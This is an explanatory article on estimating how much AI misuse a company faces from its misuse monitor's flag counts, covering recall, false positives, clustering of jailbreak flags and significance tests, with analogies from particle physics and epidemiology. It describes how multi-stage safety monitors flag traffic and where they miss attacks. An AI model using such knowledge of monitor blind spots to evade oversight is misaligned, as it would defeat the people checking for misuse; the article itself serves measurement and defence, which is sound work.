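# How uncertainty about a misuse monitor's recall affects the significance of a rise in flagged events

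## What a count of flagged events measures

Companies that offer AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude run misuse monitors. A misuse monitor is a classifier or language model that checks the traffic between users and the main model and flags suspected misuse, such as a request for malware or a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past the model's refusals). Companies count these flags to track how much misuse they face, but every monitor misses some misuse. The share a monitor catches is its recall, which companies can only estimate.

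Suppose a company's monitor raised 300 flags in one month and 400 in the next, a rise of a third. When the company tested the monitor on 50 staged attempts at misuse, it caught 30, so the best guess for its recall is 60%, though a test that small is compatible with anything from about 46% to 72%. Misuse may have risen, but the count could also have gone up because the monitor caught a larger share of the same misuse, because it raised more false alarms, or because the company had more users. How much the uncertainty about recall matters depends on what the company wants to know about the rise.

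### From score to flag

In the tests on AI agents in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), a language model rated each step of a conversation for suspicion from 1 to 10. The monitor averaged several such ratings and flagged the conversation at the first message where the average reached a threshold. Whoever runs the monitor chooses the threshold, largely based on how many false alarms the human reviewers have time to read. With a lower threshold, the monitor catches more misuse but also flags more harmless conversations. Its recall therefore depends on the threshold and can change whenever the company adjusts it.

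Working systems usually have several stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic. A classifier that uses very little compute screens every exchange by reading the main model's internal activations, and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the first stage passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar system. A fast classifier picks out messages about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model blocks any response it judges to fall into a forbidden category. Accounts that reach a risk threshold may then go to deeper automated review, and some of them to human reviewers.

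A "flag" can mean an escalation, a block or an account sent for review. In Anthropic's trial, the first stage marked about a hundred times as much traffic as the system finally flagged, so a reader can conclude very little from a count without knowing which stage it comes from.

### Recall, precision and background

Here is the first month of the example in full, for a company with a million conversations a month.

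| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Harmless | 60 | 999,540 | 999,600 |
| Total | 300 | 999,700 | 1,000,000 |

Recall, ε, is the share of misuse conversations that the monitor flags, here 240 of 400, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, 60 of 999,600, or about 0.006%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 240 of 300, or 80%. The background, b, is the expected number of false flags in the period, here 60. If s is the true number of misuse conversations, flagged or not, the expected number of flags is εs + b, or 0.6 × 400 + 60 = 300. The actual number, n, varies around that.

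The company sees only the bottom row of this table. Reviewers can measure precision in a few days by reading the 300 flagged conversations and sorting them into 240 cases of misuse and 60 false alarms. The 160 missed cases are much harder to find because they are scattered among 999,700 unflagged conversations, about one in every 6,200. Companies therefore tend to know precision better than recall.

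Precision also depends on how common misuse is, so precision measured on a benchmark can be badly misleading. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the real world but common in any benchmark made to study it. One part of their benchmark had 582 harmful conversations and 583 benign ones, and they compared monitors at a false-positive rate below 10%. On those 1,165 conversations, a monitor with 60% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would be right in about 86% of its flags. On the million conversations in the table, the same monitor would raise roughly 100,000 false flags and 240 true ones, a precision of about a quarter of one percent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

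False flags can also outnumber true ones in practice. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English chatbot conversations from 2023 for hostility and pressure aimed at the chatbot. A list of word patterns and a moderation classifier's harassment labels together flagged 3.0% of user messages. After correcting for the precision they measured on samples, they estimated the true figure at 0.90%.

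Their precision varied by category, at 82% for jailbreak patterns and 11.5% for profanity. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* found a similar spread, from 13% to 93%, in a classifier that sorts AI security incidents by type. A total across such categories can rise because users swore more that month.

### Messages, conversations, accounts

A single attack can produce one flag or dozens, depending on what the company counts. In an example from Pramod and colleagues, an AI agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor that scores every message might flag this attack many times. A count of flagged conversations would include it once, and a count of flagged accounts would combine it with everything else that user did.

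The choice of unit also changes the reported rate. In a wider search that counted any flag from either detector, Zeng and colleagues found flags on 4.96% of user turns but in 6.82% of conversations. The relative gap is larger in OpenAI's figures on mental health emergencies, which are not misuse but pose the same counting problem. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared for 0.07% of weekly users and in 0.01% of messages. The rate per message is lower because most messages from an affected user are about something else.

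Recall also depends on the unit being counted, so a recall figure measured on messages can't be applied directly to a count of conversations. Suppose a monitor has a 30% chance of catching any one harmful message, and a conversation contains five of them. If the five chances are independent, the monitor has an 83% chance of flagging the conversation at least once. They are rarely independent, however, because a disguise that works once usually works again.

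Counting accounts is complicated because one account may belong to a business that serves thousands of people. OpenAI lets these businesses attach a safety identifier to their traffic so that it can attribute behaviour to individual end users.

Whatever its unit, the count needs to be divided by traffic. If the company in the example had a million conversations in the first month and 1.33 million in the second, then both months had 300 flags per million and the rate did not rise. Published counts often come without a denominator. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half. Bans more than doubled, but neither report gives the number of accounts in use, so readers cannot tell whether the share of accounts banned changed. Platforms that host users' posts handle this better. *Measuring the Prevalence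 of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) defines prevalence as a share of views, so growth in the audience does not by itself raise the figure.

Dividing flagged events by traffic doesn't correct for a change in the monitor. Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of their system, which flagged between 0.036% and 0.073% of queries in production traffic. A company that replaced the version that flagged 0.036% with the final version, which flagged 0.050%, would see a 39% rise in flags on comparable traffic, larger than the rise in the example, even if its users hadn't changed.

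### How much chance can explain

Counts also vary by chance. When many users act independently and each is very unlikely to trigger a flag, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution. If the long-run average is μ, the probability of exactly n flags is μⁿe^(−μ)/n!. With an average of 300, even the most likely counts each occur in only about 2.3% of months. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is the square root of the average. For an average of 300 it is 17.3, so the count falls between 283 and 317 in about two months out of three.

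A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray if one could repeat the whole exercise. The counts of 300 and 400 flags each come from a single month, and both vary by chance. The standard error of the difference between them is therefore the square root of 300 + 400, or 26.5, and the rise of 100 flags is 3.8 times that. If the company knew that the long-run average was exactly 300, only the count of 400 would be subject to chance. The standard error would then be the square root of 300, or 17.3, and the rise would be 5.8 times that.

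This multiple is the significance of the rise, z. It corresponds to a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing had really changed. For z = 3.8 the p-value is about 0.00008. By convention in particle physics, a significance of 3 (p = 0.00135) counts as "evidence" and 5 (p = 0.000000287) as "discovery", according to *Discussion and guidelines on significance* (Cowan and Gross, 2009), written for physicists on the ATLAS experiment at CERN. Cowan and Gross add that a firm conclusion should also weigh how plausible the new effect is and how far one can trust the background estimate.

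A confidence interval gives a range of values rather than a yes-or-no result. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. For the rise in the example, the interval is 48 to 152 flags. The interval for the monitor's recall, 46% to 72%, is wide because it is based on only 50 staged attempts. Zeng and colleagues had an even smaller sample when they checked 29 turns that neither of their detectors had flagged. Four were missed cases (13.8%, with an interval of 5.5% to 30.6%).

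This arithmetic assumes that flags arrive independently, but often they do not. In the same data, Zeng and colleagues found 6,403 jailbreak flags but only 2,199 distinct texts, and one popular template accounted for 191 flags. When people copy prompts from each other, or one person pastes the same prompt all afternoon, flags come in bunches and the count varies more than it would under a Poisson distribution. If every flag in the example came in a bunch of four, the standard errors would double, the significance of the rise would fall from 3.8 to 1.9 standard errors, and the p-value would increase from 0.00008 to 0.03.

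Even if the significance really is 3.8, it applies to flags. It means that the average number of flags has very probably moved, and at least three changes would each produce an expected 400:

- True misuse rose from 400 to about 567 conversations, with recall still at 60%.
- True misuse stayed at 400, and recall rose from 60% to 85%.
- The background rose from 60 to 160, and nothing else changed.

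Reviewers can test for the last of these by reading the flagged events. Statistical analysis of the two totals cannot distinguish a rise in misuse from a rise in recall.

### Three questions about the same flags

People who look at a rising count tend to ask several things at once, and recall matters differently to each.

A count of flagged events can be used to test whether there is any misuse or only false alarms. In the first month the company expected 60 false flags and got 300 flags in total, an excess of 240, which is far too large to be due to chance. This test doesn't depend on the monitor's recall, because if there were no misuse, the monitor would have nothing to catch. Uncertainty about the expected number of false flags does affect the result. Recall still affects the company's chances of noticing misuse, because a monitor that misses nearly all of it produces only a small excess.

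To judge whether true misuse rose between two periods, the company doesn't need to know the monitor's recall precisely, as long as recall stayed the same. A rise in flagged events would lead to the same conclusion whether the monitor caught 30% of misuse in both periods or 60% in both. The comparison is unreliable if recall changed between the periods, for example after an update to the monitor or a shift in how attackers phrase their requests.

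The level of recall directly affects estimates of how much misuse took place and by how many cases it rose. The 240 true flags of the first month represent 400 cases if recall is 60%, about 520 if it is 46%, and about 330 if it is 72%. If recall and background did not change between the months, the 100 extra flags in the second month represent roughly 140 to 220 extra cases over the same range of recall, before allowing for chance variation in the counts.

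Particle physicists face the same problem when they count collisions. Their term for recall is "detection efficiency", and Cowan and Gross treat it as an unknown with its own margin of error. Epidemiologists use the term "sensitivity", and they apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate the share of people who are ill from the share who test positive. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* includes guidance on when to apply that correction to labels on online content.

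## Where uncertainty about recall enters the calculation

To estimate misuse from flags, a company needs three counts: the flags themselves, a count that shows how many flags harmless traffic produces, and a count that shows how much misuse the monitor catches. Davison and Sartori (2008), in *The Banff Challenge*, worked out the statistics of this three-count model for particle physics, as part of an exercise in which one participant made up artificial data and others tried to recover the signal hidden in it. For a monitor, the three counts work like this:

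- The number of flags in a period, n, follows a Poisson distribution with mean εs + b.
- The company runs the monitor on known harmless traffic, t times as much as it had in the period. The number of false flags there, c, follows a Poisson distribution with mean tb.
- The company runs the monitor on m known cases of misuse. On average the monitor catches εm of them.

The known harmless traffic and the known misuse make up the calibration set. The company estimates b as c/t and ε as the share of known cases caught, and then solves for the true misuse count:

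s = (n − b)/ε

The estimated number of misuse events is the flag count minus the background, divided by recall. An error in the background therefore shifts the estimate by a fixed amount, while an error in recall changes it by a percentage.

Davison and Sartori treat the calibration count for recall as Poisson too. A monitor can't catch more than m out of m cases, so the binomial distribution fits better here. It gives recall a standard error of √(ε(1−ε)/m), and dividing by ε gives the relative uncertainty of recall:

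ρ = √((1−ε)/(εm))

For the monitor that caught 30 of 50 staged attempts, ρ is 11.5%. The Poisson version would give 18%.

Suppose a company has the same traffic in two successive months and counts 400 flags in the first and 520 in the second. It estimates the background separately each month and gets 200 both times, with a standard error σ_b of 20.

### Testing whether there is any misuse

A test for whether any misuse is present assumes s = 0, so εs is zero whatever the recall, and recall does not affect the p-value. Rolke and López derived this in *Testing for a Signal* using a likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the data fit the best value of s with how well they fit s = 0. The recall estimate fits equally well in both cases, so it drops out of the comparison.

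Davison and Sartori work through an example with 1 event, a background count of 8 from a run 27 times as long, and an efficiency count of 14 from a run of length 80. The estimated background is 8/27, or 0.30, the estimated efficiency is 14/80, or 0.175, and the estimated signal is (1 − 0.30)/0.175, or about 4. The p-value for no signal is 0.163, and it depends only on the event count, the background count and the relative length of the background run. Doubling the efficiency count to 28 would halve the estimated signal to about 2 but leave the p-value unchanged.

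Uncertainty about the background does change the p-value. Canonero and Cowan (2026), in *Discovery Sensitivity for a Counting Experiment with Background Uncertainty*, give the significance when the background comes from a separate count, which in the notation used here is:

z = √( 2[ n ln((1+t)n/(n+c)) + c ln((1+t)c/(t(n+c))) ] )

For the first month of the example, a background of 200 ± 20 corresponds to 100 false flags on half a month's worth of harmless traffic (c = 100, t = 0.5). The formula gives z = 6.6. A company that knew the background was exactly 200 would get 12.4. A common shortcut, which divides the excess by √(b + σ_b²), gives 8.2. That is too high, because the shortcut is accurate only when the excess and σ_b² are both small compared with b.

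Even a small uncertainty in the background matters when the significance threshold is high. With a background of exactly 100, reaching a significance of 5 takes 155 events. Cranmer found in *Frequentist Hypothesis Testing with Background Uncertainty* that a 5% uncertainty in the background raises this to 161 events under one popular method and 167 under a stricter one.

Recall does affect the test's power, its chance of detecting real misuse. Rolke and López calculated the power for a background of 50, estimated from a control sample of the same size. With perfect recall, 52 cases of misuse give a 90% chance of reaching a significance of 3. Power depends on recall and the number of cases only through their product, εs, so a monitor with 50% recall would need 104 cases for the same chance, and one with 10% recall would need 520.

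The meaning of a negative result therefore depends on recall. If the company finds no significant excess and its recall is 50%, it can say it would probably have noticed 104 cases. If recall might be as low as 25%, it can only say this about 208 cases. Physicists have several methods for turning such statements into formal upper limits, and all of them need an estimate of recall.

Recall complicates the calculation when a company combines several counts in a single test, for example from a chat app and from business customers, on the assumption that the same wave of misuse raises both. Rolke and López (2008), in *A Test for the Presence of a Signal, with Multiple Channels*, showed that such a test depends on the ratio of recall between the channels, though still not on its absolute level. If recall is twice as high in the chat app, a real wave that splits evenly between the two should produce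 twice as large an excess there, and the test accounts for this.

### Testing whether misuse rose

For two months, the estimated ratio of new misuse to old is:

R = (n₂ − b₂)/(n₁ − b₁) × ε₁/ε₂

In the example, the net counts are 200 and 320. If recall did not change, it cancels and the ratio is 1.6.

Physicists rely on the same cancellation. In *First Measurements of Inclusive W and Z Cross Sections*, Acosta, Affolder and colleagues measured how often collisions at Fermilab produced W and Z bosons, two kinds of particle. They knew the total number of collisions only to within 6%, so each rate had an uncertainty of at least 6%. Both rates shared that error, so it cancelled when they divided one by the other, and the ratio had a total uncertainty of about 2%.

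When recall may differ between the months, its uncertainty stays in the calculation. It is easiest to work with the logarithm of the ratio, because independent relative errors then add as squares:

Var(ln R) ≈ (n₁ + σ₁²)/(n₁ − b₁)² + (n₂ + σ₂²)/(n₂ − b₂)² + ρ₁² + ρ₂² − 2C

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors of the two backgrounds, and C is the covariance between the relative errors of the two recall estimates, which is zero if the company measures recall independently each month. The significance of the rise is ln R divided by the square root of this variance. In the example, the contributions are:

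| Source of variance | First month | Second month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting noise | 0.0100 | 0.0051 | 0.0151 |
| Background | 0.0100 | 0.0039 | 0.0139 |
| Recall, if ρ = 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| Recall, if ρ = 20% | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0800 |

If recall did not change, only the first two rows count toward the variance, which is 0.0290. The standard error is then 0.170, and ln 1.6 is 0.470, so z is 2.76 (p = 0.003). With separate recall estimates, each with a ρ of 10%, z falls to 2.12 (p = 0.017). With a ρ of 20%, it falls to 1.42 (p = 0.08), which most people would not accept as evidence of a rise.

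Uncertainty about recall contributes 2ρ² in total. This exceeds the background's contribution once ρ is above about 8.3%, and the contributions of background and counting noise combined once ρ is above about 12%. For a monitor with 50% recall, ρ is 1/√m, so these thresholds correspond to about 144 and 69 labelled cases of misuse per month. A company with fewer than 69 should work on its recall estimate first, while one with many more than 144 would gain more from a better background estimate.

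A company that measures recall every month gets a less significant rise than one that never measures it, because the second company assumes that recall stayed the same. Its z of 2.76 applies only if that assumption is true, and it has to defend the assumption without measurements, for instance by showing that it kept the same monitor and threshold and that users tried the same kinds of attack. The first company's z of 1.42 applies if all it knows about recall comes from two small tests.

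If the company believes that recall typically drifts by some percentage δ from one month to the next, it can take a middle course and add δ² to the variance in place of the recall terms. In the example, z stays above 2 as long as δ is below about 16%.

Testing both months' monitors on the same labelled cases also helps. If the set contains too many easy attacks, both recall estimates come out too high, and much of the error cancels in the ratio. With a ρ of 20% in each month and a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, recall contributes 0.02 to the variance, the same as two independent estimates with a ρ of 10%. But this only corrects for changes in the monitor. If attackers have switched to new methods, testing on old attacks doesn't measure how well the monitor catches the new ones.

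Shared errors matter for the background as well. If the background was the same in both months and the company used a single estimate of 200 ± 20 for both, an error in that estimate would move both net counts in the same direction. The background's contribution would fall from 0.0139 to 0.0014, and z with unchanged recall would rise from 2.76 to about 3.7.

### How large a change in recall would explain the rise

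A company that can't measure recall well can still calculate how much recall would have to have changed to explain the observed rise by itself. This break-even recall ratio, new recall divided by old recall, equals the ratio of the net counts, (n₂ − b₂)/(n₁ − b₁), which is 1.6 in the example. An increase in recall from 50% to 80%, or from 30% to 48%, would explain the whole rise with no change in misuse.

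The ratio of the raw counts, 520/400, is only 1.3, but half of the first month's flags were false, and better recall wouldn't make those more numerous. The raw ratio therefore understates how much recall would have to improve to explain the rise. Recall also can't exceed 100%. If the company knows that recall was above 62.5% in the first month, then recall can't have increased by a factor of 1.6 and can't be the whole explanation.

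A much smaller change in recall would make the rise unconvincing. The 95% interval for the ratio of net counts runs from 1.15 to 2.23, so if recall rose by a factor of 1.15, from 50% to about 57%, the rest of the rise would be only borderline significant at the 5% level.

Vianello (2017), in *Significance of an excess in a counting experiment*, recommends a similar check to astronomers, who compare counts from a patch of sky or stretch of time that may contain a source with counts from one that doesn't. A simulated gamma-ray burst had a significance of 5.7 if the two measurements were perfectly comparable. A 10% error in either the background or the relative efficiency of the two measurements lowered the significance to 5.0, and a 20% error lowered it to 4.5. Vianello concluded that anyone claiming a significance above 5 would have to show that such errors were no larger than about 10%.

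The same formula applies to the earlier example, in which flags rose from 300 to 400. If every flag is correct and recall stayed at 60%, the significance of the rise is 3.8. It falls to 2.5 if recall rose to 66%, to 1.4 if recall rose to 72%, and to zero if recall rose to 80%, which would account for the entire increase. Staged tests on 50 attempts could not reliably distinguish any of these higher recall values from 60%.

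### Estimating how much misuse there was

The estimate for a single month, (n − b)/ε, has no second recall figure to cancel the first. Its relative variance is:

(n + σ_b²)/(n − b)² + ρ²

With 50% recall, the first month's 200 net flags represent 400 cases. The standard error of that estimate is 57 cases if the company knows recall exactly, 69 if ρ is 10%, and 98 if ρ is 20%. Uncertainty about recall also adds to the standard error of the estimated number of extra cases in the second month, so a company can be confident that misuse rose and still be unsure by how many cases.

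Uncertainty about recall contributes more to the variance than uncertainty about the background when ρ is greater than σ_b/(n − b). That threshold is 20/200, or 10%, in the first month and 20/320, or about 6%, in the second. It falls as misuse grows if the background stays the same, so a smaller uncertainty about recall is enough to outweigh the uncertainty about the background.

If there is no background, the only competitor is counting noise, which has a relative size of 1/√n. Recall outweighs it once

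n > εm/(1−ε)

For the monitor that caught 30 of 50 staged attempts, the relative error from counting flags falls to ρ, the relative standard error of the recall estimate, at 75 flags. Further flags improve the estimate of total attempts less and less, because its relative error can't fall below ρ.

When counts are very large, counting noise can be a small part of the total error, as it was in a measurement of W bosons at Fermilab. *Definition and Treatment of Systematic Uncertainties in High Energy Physics and Astrophysics* (Sinervo, 2003) discusses an early version of the result, based on about 38,000 candidate events. The physicists calculated the production rate the way a company would calculate misuse, by subtracting the background from the candidates, then dividing by detection efficiency and by the number of collisions. They got 2.64 nanobarns (a unit for how readily a process occurs),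 with an error of 0.01 from counting noise and 0.18 from everything else. A hundred times as many events would have barely reduced the total error.

Uncertainty about detection efficiency, the chance of detecting a W boson, accounted for only part of the 0.18. Based on Acosta and colleagues' published figures for W bosons that decay to electrons, counting noise contributed about 0.5%, the background 0.8%, and detection efficiency 2.0%. The number of collisions contributed the most, 6%. *W and Z Production at the Tevatron* lists errors of similar size for other measurements at the same collider. An AI company has records of its own traffic, so it has no equivalent of the 6% error. Without that error, detection efficiency would have been the largest source of error in the W boson measurement, even though the physicists knew it nearly six times as precisely as the company knows its recall from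 50 staged attempts.

Sinervo's review also separates errors that shrink with more calibration data from errors that don't. The Fermilab physicists measured part of their efficiency on Z bosons, and the error in that measurement shrank as they collected more of them. They estimated the background by assuming that two properties of the background events were unrelated, and collecting more events would not have corrected the estimate if that assumption was wrong. The formula for ρ covers only the first kind of error. If labelled cases are easier to catch than live misuse, recall on live traffic will be lower than the estimate, and adding more labelled cases of the same sort won't correct it.

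### Flags that come in bunches

So far we have calculated the counting noise as if flags arrived independently, but a single campaign of scripted or copied prompts can produce dozens of them. *Compound Markov counting processes and their applications to modeling infinitesimally over-dispersed systems* (2010) points out that when independent Poisson events arrive in batches, the total varies more than a Poisson count unless every batch has size one. A standard remedy, which *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (2024) applies to medical and toxicological data, is to multiply the Poisson variance by a dispersion factor, φ.

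If campaigns arrive independently and each produces K flags, φ is the average of K² divided by the average of K, so large campaigns affect it disproportionately. Suppose 400 flags consist of 360 single flags and one campaign of 40. The average campaign has only 1.1 flags, but φ is (360 + 1,600)/400, or 4.9. In the chatbot data of Zeng and colleagues, each distinct jailbreak text accounted for 2.9 flags on average. If each text counts as one campaign, φ is at least 2.9.

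The earlier formulas account for clustering if the counting variance n is replaced with φn. If all flags in the two-month example come in bunches of four, the contribution of counting noise rises from 0.0151 to 0.0603, and z with unchanged recall falls from 2.76 to 1.73. Uncertainty about recall now outweighs background and counting noise together only when ρ is above 19%, rather than 12%. At 50% recall, that corresponds to 27 labelled cases per month instead of 69. The 8.3% threshold for outweighing the background alone stays the same, provided that clustering hasn't also made the background estimate less certain.

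For a single month with no background flags, the threshold becomes n > φεm/(1−ε). If the monitor caught 30 of 50 staged attempts and flags come in bunches of four, the threshold rises from 75 flags to 300. Uncertainty about recall then matters less relative to uncertainty in the count, but only because bunching makes the count less reliable.

Labelled cases can cluster too, which has the opposite effect. Suppose the 50 staged attempts are ten attacks with five variations each, and the monitor either catches or misses all five variations of an attack. The test then contains only ten independent results, so ρ is 26% rather than 11.5%. If flags and labelled cases cluster to the same degree, the two effects cancel and the threshold returns to εm/(1−ε).

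### When misuse is rare

Epidemiologists usually work with shares of a population instead of counts. Let p* be the share of conversations that the monitor flags and f its false-positive rate. The Rogan–Gladen estimate of p, the true share of misuse, is:

p = (p* − f)/(ε − f)

This is the same correction as (n − b)/ε. The only difference is that b is the number of false flags among harmless conversations, whereas f in this formula first applies to all conversations, and the −f in the denominator makes up for that. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, also give the variance from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper. For N conversations, m labelled cases of misuse and r labelled harmless conversations, it is:

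Var(p) = [ p*(1−p*)/N + p²ε(1−ε)/m + (1−p)²f(1−f)/r ] / (ε − f)²

The three terms inside the brackets come from counting noise, recall and the false-positive rate. The recall term is multiplied by p², which is tiny when misuse is rare, while the false-positive term is multiplied by (1−p)², which is then close to 1.

Uncertainty about recall can matter far less than uncertainty about the false-positive rate, as an example from Edwards and colleagues shows. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly cleared 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with almost no infections. About 80% of the variance came from uncertainty about the false-positive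 rate, which was estimated from just 32 people, and nearly all the rest came from counting noise. Uncertainty about the test's recall contributed about 0.01%.

Misuse of AI models is much rarer than that. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is misuse, and that a monitor has a recall of 80%, estimated from 100 labelled cases, and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. With 10,000 labelled harmless conversations, the company would expect only five false flags, and the resulting error in p would be almost three times p. The error from recall would be only 5% of p. It would exceed the error from the false-positive rate only if the company had more than about 31 million labelled harmless conversations, and would exceed counting noise only with more than about 36 million conversations of live traffic.

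The same calculation shows how to divide a labelling budget between harmless conversations and cases of misuse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to language models that grade other models' answers, and derives a rule for how many labelled examples of each type give the shortest confidence interval. The rule uses the share that the judge marks as positive in place of the true share, which is reasonable when the judge makes few errors relative to the size of both classes. For the monitor above, the rule gives about 86 harmless conversations for each labelled case of misuse. But most of this monitor's flags are false, so the flagged share is nearly six times the true share. Minimising the variance directly gives about 560 harmless conversations for each case of misuse.

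*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes Rogan and Gladen's confidence interval, which is based on this variance, as known to perform poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

### Reading the flags

Companies can have people read the flags instead of labeling 31 million harmless conversations. In a million conversations, the monitor above would raise about 580 flags, of which 80 would be correct and 500 false. Once reviewers have read all 580, the company can count the correct ones, t, rather than predict how many are false. It can then estimate misuse as t/ε, with a relative variance of 1/t + ρ².

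This nearly eliminates the false-positive term, which was by far the largest source of error, and leaves mainly counting noise and uncertainty about recall. Uncertainty about recall becomes the larger of the two once the number of correct flags exceeds εm/(1−ε), which is 400 for this monitor. Reaching that number takes about five million conversations and requires reading about 2,900 flags.

Suppose that in the two-month example, reviewers read every flag and uphold 200 in the first month and 320 in the second. The ratio is still 1.6, but uncertainty about recall now adds more to the ratio's uncertainty than all other sources combined if ρ is above 6.4%. At 50% recall, this happens with fewer than about 246 labelled cases per month. The table compares the significance of the rise under different conditions.

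| ρ in each month | Labelled cases per month, at 50% recall | z, background 200 ± 20 | z, same but flags in bunches of four | z, independent flags, all reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (recall unchanged) | – | 2.76 | 1.73 | 5.21 |
| 10% | 100 | 2.12 | 1.53 | 2.80 |
| 20% | 25 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 1.58 |

Review nearly doubles the significance if recall did not change. But if the company has only 25 labelled cases per month, review raises the significance from 1.42 to 1.58, which is hardly worth the effort. Reviewers cannot find the misuse that the monitor missed.

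Reviewers also make mistakes, so review removes most of the false flags but not all. If they wrongly uphold 5% of the 200 false flags in a month, 10 remain. The company could save effort by reading only a random sample. Reading 80 of the 400 flags in the first month would give the number of false ones to within about 20.

The company can't, however, save effort by reviewing one month's flags and reusing the result. Lee and colleagues show that a correction based on the share of positive verdicts that are correct becomes inaccurate when the true share of positives changes, even if the judge itself hasn't changed. In the first month of the example, half of the flags were correct. If the company applied that figure to the second month's 520 flags, it would count 260 correct flags instead of 320 and report a rise of 30%, when the number of correct flags had actually risen by 60%.

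## How statistical methods handle an uncertain recall, tested by simulation

The variance formulas so far treat every error as small and roughly bell-shaped. That is reasonable for hundreds of flags and a well-tested monitor, but not for a month with two flags or a monitor that caught 3 of 20 labelled cases. Rolke, López and Conrad, in *Limits and Confidence Intervals in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, report that in searches for rare particle decays, some intervals based on this kind of approximation contained the true value less than half the time, although they should have contained it 90% of the time.

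Physicists have three better ways to handle an unknown recall. They can average over its plausible values, use the value that fits the data best, or give every unknown quantity a probability distribution. All three start from the three-count model, which counts flags, false flags on known harmless traffic, and catches among known misuse.

### Averaging over recall

Cousins and Highland (1992) wrote *Incorporating Systematic Uncertainties into an Upper Limit* for physicists who had seen few or no events and wanted to say how large the signal could still be. An upper limit is the largest true count that the data do not rule out at a chosen confidence level.

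If there are s cases of misuse in a month with no background, and the monitor's recall is ε, the chance of seeing no flags is e^(−εs). This chance falls to 10% when εs is 2.30, so a month with no flags gives a 90% upper limit of 2.30 expected flags. At a recall of 60%, this is 3.84 cases of misuse.

When recall is uncertain, the calculation has three steps:

- Choose a distribution for recall, usually a normal one, centred on the estimate and with a relative spread of ρ.
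- For a candidate value of s, work out the chance of seeing as few flags as the monitor raised at each possible recall, and average these chances over the distribution.
- Raise s until the average falls to 10%.

For small ρ and no background, the result is approximately

U = U₀[1 + (U₀ − n)ρ²/2]

where U₀ is the limit for an exactly known recall and n is the number of flags. Both limits are in expected flags. With no flags, Cousins and Highland's own simulation gave limits of 2.33, 2.42 and 2.60 for a ρ of 10%, 20% and 30%, compared with 2.30 for an exact recall. The formula gives 2.33, 2.41 and 2.54, so it is slightly too low once ρ reaches 30%.

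The limit barely changes because errors in the two directions nearly cancel. At 2.30 expected flags, the chance of seeing none is 10%. That chance rises to 12.6% if recall is a tenth lower than the estimate and falls to 7.9% if it is a tenth higher. The average of the two is 10.3%. The remaining difference depends on ρ², so statisticians call the effect second order.

For the monitor that caught 30 of 50 staged attempts, a month without flags gives an upper limit of 3.90 cases, compared with 3.84 if recall were known to be exactly 60%. Testing the monitor on 500 attempts instead of 50 would barely change the limit. But if recall on the attacks people actually use is 20% rather than 60%, the limit is 11.5 cases. After a quiet month, a company should therefore worry less about the size of its test set than about whether it resembles real misuse.

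*Including Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Construction for Poisson Statistics* (Conrad, Botner and colleagues, 2003) describes a search by the AMANDA neutrino telescope that found no events, with an expected background of 0.01 events. The detection efficiency was uncertain by about 25% and the background by about 30%. Together, these uncertainties raised the upper limit by about 10%. The formula gives an increase of about 7% from the efficiency uncertainty alone.

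The effect grows with the number of flags. When n is large, U₀ − n is about 1.28√n, and the formula approximates adding the squares of counting noise and recall error, as the variance formulas do. Both approaches therefore give the same number of flags at which recall error starts to outweigh counting noise, which is 75 for this monitor.

### Using the recall that fits best

Rolke and colleagues use profile likelihood, which needs no averaging. The likelihood is the probability of the observed counts for given values of s, ε and b. For each candidate s, the method uses the recall ε and background b that make the observed counts most probable.

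Suppose reviewers uphold 12 flags in a month and reject the rest, leaving no background, and the monitor caught 30 of 50 staged attempts. The best fit is 20 cases of misuse and a recall of 60%. If there were instead 33 cases, the 12 flags would suggest a recall of 36%, while the staged test would still suggest 60%. The recall that makes both results together most probable is then 54.5%.

Dividing the probability of the data at this compromise by their probability at the best fit gives the ratio λ. The quantity −2 ln λ measures how poorly 33 cases fit, and here it is 2.87. A 90% interval contains every s for which −2 ln λ is below 2.71, so 33 lies just outside. The interval runs from 11.6 to 32.5 cases. With a recall of exactly 60% it would run from 11.9 to 31.1, so with only 12 flags the uncertainty about recall again widens the interval only slightly.

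The method needs adjusting when counts are very low. For a month with no flags, the unadjusted method gives an upper limit of 1.35 expected flags, even though a month with 1.35 expected flags has a 26% chance of producing none. Rolke and colleagues found that without an adjustment for zero counts, some nominal 90% intervals contained the true value less than 68% of the time. For a count of zero, they extrapolate from the limits for one and two flags. They call this ad hoc but defend it by arguing that the resulting intervals have the right coverage.

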